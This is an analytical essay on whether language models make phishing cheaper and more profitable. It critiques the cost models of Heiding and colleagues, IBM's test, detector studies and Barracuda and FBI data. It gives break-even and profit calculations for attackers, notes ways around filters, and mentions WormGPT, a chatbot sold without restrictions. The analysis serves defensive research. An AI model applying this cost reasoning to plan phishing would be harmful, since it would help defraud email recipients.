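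The 16 hours spent on the human-written email come to only 1.2 minutes for each of the 800 recipients, or 8.6 minutes for each of the roughly 112 clicks. ChatGPT's email took about 3.4 seconds of work per click. At its 11% click rate, it would have reached 112 clicks if IBM had sent it to about 218 more people.

For an attacker with a long list of addresses, the specialists' 24 extra clicks are therefore worth no more than the cost of sending another 218 emails. An attacker targeting one particular company has no one else to email, and might well think those clicks are worth two days' work.

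### Break-even revenue

In the 2024 journal version of their first study, Heiding and colleagues tried to put a price on the time saved. Their model treats the attacker's time as the only cost, and calculates how much each successful attack must earn to cover it:

Break-even revenue = (hourly wage × hours worked) ÷ (click rate × number of targets)

The wage is $34.55, the average for US private-sector employees in January 2024, and there are 112 targets. For the V-Triad email, the researchers assume 590 minutes of work, which costs $339.74. At a click rate of 66%, 112 targets produce about 74 clicks, so each click must earn $4.60. (The experiment's rate was 69%, which would give $4.40.)

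| Email | Time for 112 targets | Cost of time | Click rate used | Break-even revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Triad | 590 minutes | $339.74 | 66% | $4.60 |
| Hybrid | 127 minutes | $73.13 | 43% | $1.52 |
| Ordinary phishing | 15 minutes | $8.64 | 19% | $0.41 |
| GPT-4 | 5 minutes | $2.88 | 30% | $0.09 |

The last column of the paper's table shows what the attacker must earn from each success to break even, where "success" means only a click. The table mislabels this as the cost per attack attempt, and defines an attempt as one email. In this model, a V-Triad email costs $3.03 per recipient and a GPT-4 email costs 2.6 cents. If one click in 40 led to any money, the attacker would need about $184 from each paying victim of the V-Triad email and about $3.40 from each paying victim of the GPT-4 email.

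The results depend mostly on the time estimates, which are the weakest part of the cost model because nobody timed an attacker. The 590 minutes, or about five per person, is based on how long the volunteers took to fill in the sign-up survey, as a stand-in for the time an attacker would need to find the same information. The researchers say they also based the hybrid's 127 minutes on the survey, but they don't explain why collecting the information would take only about a fifth as long.

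Most of the work on the V-Triad email, like GPT-4's, had to be done only once rather than 112 times, because everyone in that arm got the same gift-card offer with their own name on it. If the V-Triad work had taken an hour, the break-even revenue would have been 47 cents rather than $4.60. An estimate of five minutes per person makes more sense for real spear phishing, but the 66% click rate comes from a barely personalised email.

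In the paper's fifth scenario, a model does the background research as well as the writing. The scenario assumes 15 minutes of work in total and the V-Triad's click rate, which gives a break-even revenue of 12 cents, about 97% less than $4.60. In May 2024, Heiding and colleagues wrote in the Harvard Business Review that automating the whole process cuts the cost of phishing by more than 95%. The article doesn't show how they calculated this. If the figure came from the fifth scenario, it rested on assumptions about a system that the journal paper still described as future work.

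### Timing the work

Heiding and colleagues timed the work when they repeated the study in 2024. Two researchers collected information on four people by hand, and the team wrote an email to each. The research took 23 minutes and 27 seconds on average and the writing another 10 minutes and 10 seconds, about 34 minutes per target. Checking and correcting the automated system's work took 2 minutes and 41 seconds per email, or 92% less. A fully automated email took no human time and cost about four cents in model fees.

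At the US wage, 34 minutes of work costs about $19, so doing it for four cents saves more than 99%. At $2.25 an hour, the researchers' figure for the global average wage, it still saves about 97%. The claim of a 95% saving therefore holds for research and writing, which are only part of the cost of an attack.

Four targets is a very small sample, and the researchers were timing themselves against a tool they had built. They also tried to collect as much information as the tool did, which may be more than a human attacker would collect. In the German university test, Czybik and colleagues allowed their expert only five minutes of research and two minutes of writing per target, and 24.2% of recipients still clicked.

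The 34 minutes is the time to write to one person, whereas IBM's team spent 16 hours on a single email for 800 people, so the two figures don't conflict. Tailoring an email to each of the 800 employees, at 34 minutes each, would take around 450 hours, or 11 working weeks. Automating that work would probably save far more time than IBM described, but IBM's test didn't attempt it.

In the German test, the expert's hand-written emails drew more than twice as many clicks per recipient as the automated system's, but each click cost more. The automated system needed about 45 seconds of computing time per person and cost less than three cents per email, or about 30 cents per click. Each click on a hand-written email took 29 minutes of the expert's time. That time would cost about $1.09 at the global average wage, and an expert in phishing would presumably charge more.

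### From clicks to profit

The 2026 paper on the repeat also has a fuller economic model, which includes what happens after the click:

Profit per email = (payoff × click rate × share of clicks that pay) − fixed costs − (hourly wage × hours worked)

Heiding and colleagues used an industry estimate of $136 for the payoff from each successful attack. They set the fixed costs at one cent per email for the internet domains used to send it, plus four cents if the attacker uses language models. They found no credible estimate of the share of clicks that lead to a payoff, so they used low, medium and high rates of 0.6%, 2.35% and 7.9% from legitimate online marketing.

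At the medium value, an automated email with a 54% click rate brings in about $1.72 on average. In the cost model, each email takes one minute of human time, so an hour's work earns about $66 more than an average US job would pay. A human expert's email brings in about the same but takes 30 minutes, so the expert earns $31 an hour less than that job would pay.

The share of clicks that earn the attacker money is a guess, as the researchers acknowledge. People who have already fallen for an email may be easier to deceive again, or they may notice something wrong on the fake page. In the study of three Central European companies, about half of those who visited the phishing page at one company entered their login details. That share is far higher than 7.9%, but an attacker would still have to turn the stolen passwords into money.

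A bigger problem is that the model counts 30 minutes of work for every human-written email sent and 15 minutes for every ordinary spam email, although everyone in each of those groups got the same text. The 2024 model counted the 15 minutes once for the whole mailing. This is why ordinary phishing appears to lose $33 an hour. If a scammer spent 15 minutes on one spam email and sent it to 1,000 people, the paper's other figures imply earnings of about $357 for less than $9 of work. The paper's headline claim, that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable, comes from the same model.

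The paper also lists a hybrid profit of $7.40 an hour at the medium value and US wages, but its time of 4 minutes and 24 seconds per email would give a loss of about $11. The researchers may have averaged the hourly profits of individual emails, which gives too much weight to the quick ones.

An attacker first has to build the system. Based on their own work, the researchers estimate that this takes 260 hours, which costs $16,120 at a machine learning engineer's wage. With the time spent phishing valued at the global average wage, the attacker would recover that cost after emailing 2,832 people if the share of clicks that make money is high, 9,878 if it is medium and 45,860 if it is low.

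The paper's own figures don't support its further claim that AI beats human experts from about 5,000 targets, whatever the share. With 5,000 targets and the medium share, the AI system would still have lost about $8,000, while human experts would have made about $3,000, though the work would take them 2,500 hours. The system would overtake them only at about 15,500 targets.

### Limits other than writing

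The 2024 paper argues formally that cheaper phishing leads to more of it. A profit-maximising attacker targets a person whenever the chance of success times the revenue exceeds the cost. Suppose a click from a given person is worth $2 on average. The V-Triad email would bring in $1.32 (66% of $2) but cost $3.03, so the attacker would not send it. The hybrid email would bring in 86 cents (43% of $2) and cost 65 cents, so the attacker would send it.

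This logic holds if nothing else changes, but it doesn't show how large the effect is. If research and writing made up a tenth of the cost of an attack, making them free would cut the total by only a tenth. Attackers may also have had little need for the saving. Carruthers told TechRepublic in 2023 that attackers were already highly effective without generative AI, and asked why they would invest more in something that already paid so well.

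Delivering the emails also costs money, though apparently not much. Heiding and colleagues estimate that spam filters start to flag a domain after about 100 emails, but a new domain costs only about $1. Filters that look at the text may not be much of an obstacle either. Czybik and colleagues exempted their emails from the university's filter during the experiment, but when they ran 3,949 emails through it, it flagged only one.

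A filter can also check things that better writing doesn't change. Liu, Teoh and colleagues (2026) found in *PiMRef* that spear phishing emails written by language models could get past several existing detectors. They built a detector that works out who an email claims to be from and checks whether the sender's address belongs to that person or organisation. It caught 86.4% of 14,672 model-written spear phishing emails. An attacker could avoid this check by hijacking a genuine account, but that takes work other than writing.

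After the click, the attacker may need to get past a second login step, such as a code sent to the victim's phone, and then turn the access into money. The 2026 model leaves out the time this takes, so the researchers say their profit estimates are probably too high. An attacker who can handle only a few stolen accounts a day gains little from a system that delivers hundreds.

### What criminals have done with it

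When IBM published its test in October 2023, X-Force had not seen criminals use generative AI widely in phishing, but it had seen tools such as WormGPT, a chatbot without the usual restrictions, for sale on online forums.

IBM's account had changed by about 2025. In *With generative AI, social engineering gets more dangerous—and harder to spot*, Kosinski and Carruthers write that many attackers now use generative AI like an assistant, to build websites, write malicious code and draft phishing emails. They add that security experts had not yet found meaningful numbers of malicious AI agents, which could run much of an attack by themselves. The article still repeats the comparison of five minutes with 16 hours.

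Researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago, working with the email security company Barracuda, produced the best measurement of criminals' use of language models. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) describes how they trained detectors to recognise AI-written text in malicious and unwanted emails from February 2022 to April 2025. Emails sent before ChatGPT's release were almost certainly written by people, so the researchers could use them to check the detectors' false alarm rate.

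They estimated that by April 2025, models had written at least 51% of spam but only about 14% of the emails in business email compromise, a fraud in which the attacker typically poses as a manager or supplier to obtain a payment. Much spam is advertising, so the lower figure is a better measure of targeted fraud. The data came from emails that Barracuda had detected, so the true shares are higher if AI helps emails escape detection.

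The study's lead author told Columbia's engineering school that attackers mainly used AI to improve their writing rather than to change their strategies. This suggests that many criminals were using models to correct mistakes, not to research and write to each target individually, as the experiments did. Liu and colleagues cite a much higher industry figure, that 82.6% of phishing emails contain AI-generated content, but this could include emails that criminals wrote and a model polished.

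It is even harder to estimate how much money criminals have made from phishing emails written by language models. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists 191,561 complaints about phishing and spoofing. The bureau also counted complaints involving AI for the first time. According to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*, these accounted for about 4% of the $20.9 billion in total reported losses. Most of the AI-linked losses, $632 million, came from investment fraud. AI-linked losses from business email compromise were $30.3 million, about 1% of the $3 billion the FBI reports for that crime.

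These figures can't be used to work out how much AI-written phishing has cost. The FBI labelled a complaint as AI-related only if the person complaining mentioned AI, and most people who receive a well-written phishing email can't tell whether AI wrote it. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI said its numbers could be too low. Even a perfect count of losses from AI-written emails would include money that criminals would have stolen anyway with emails they wrote themselves.
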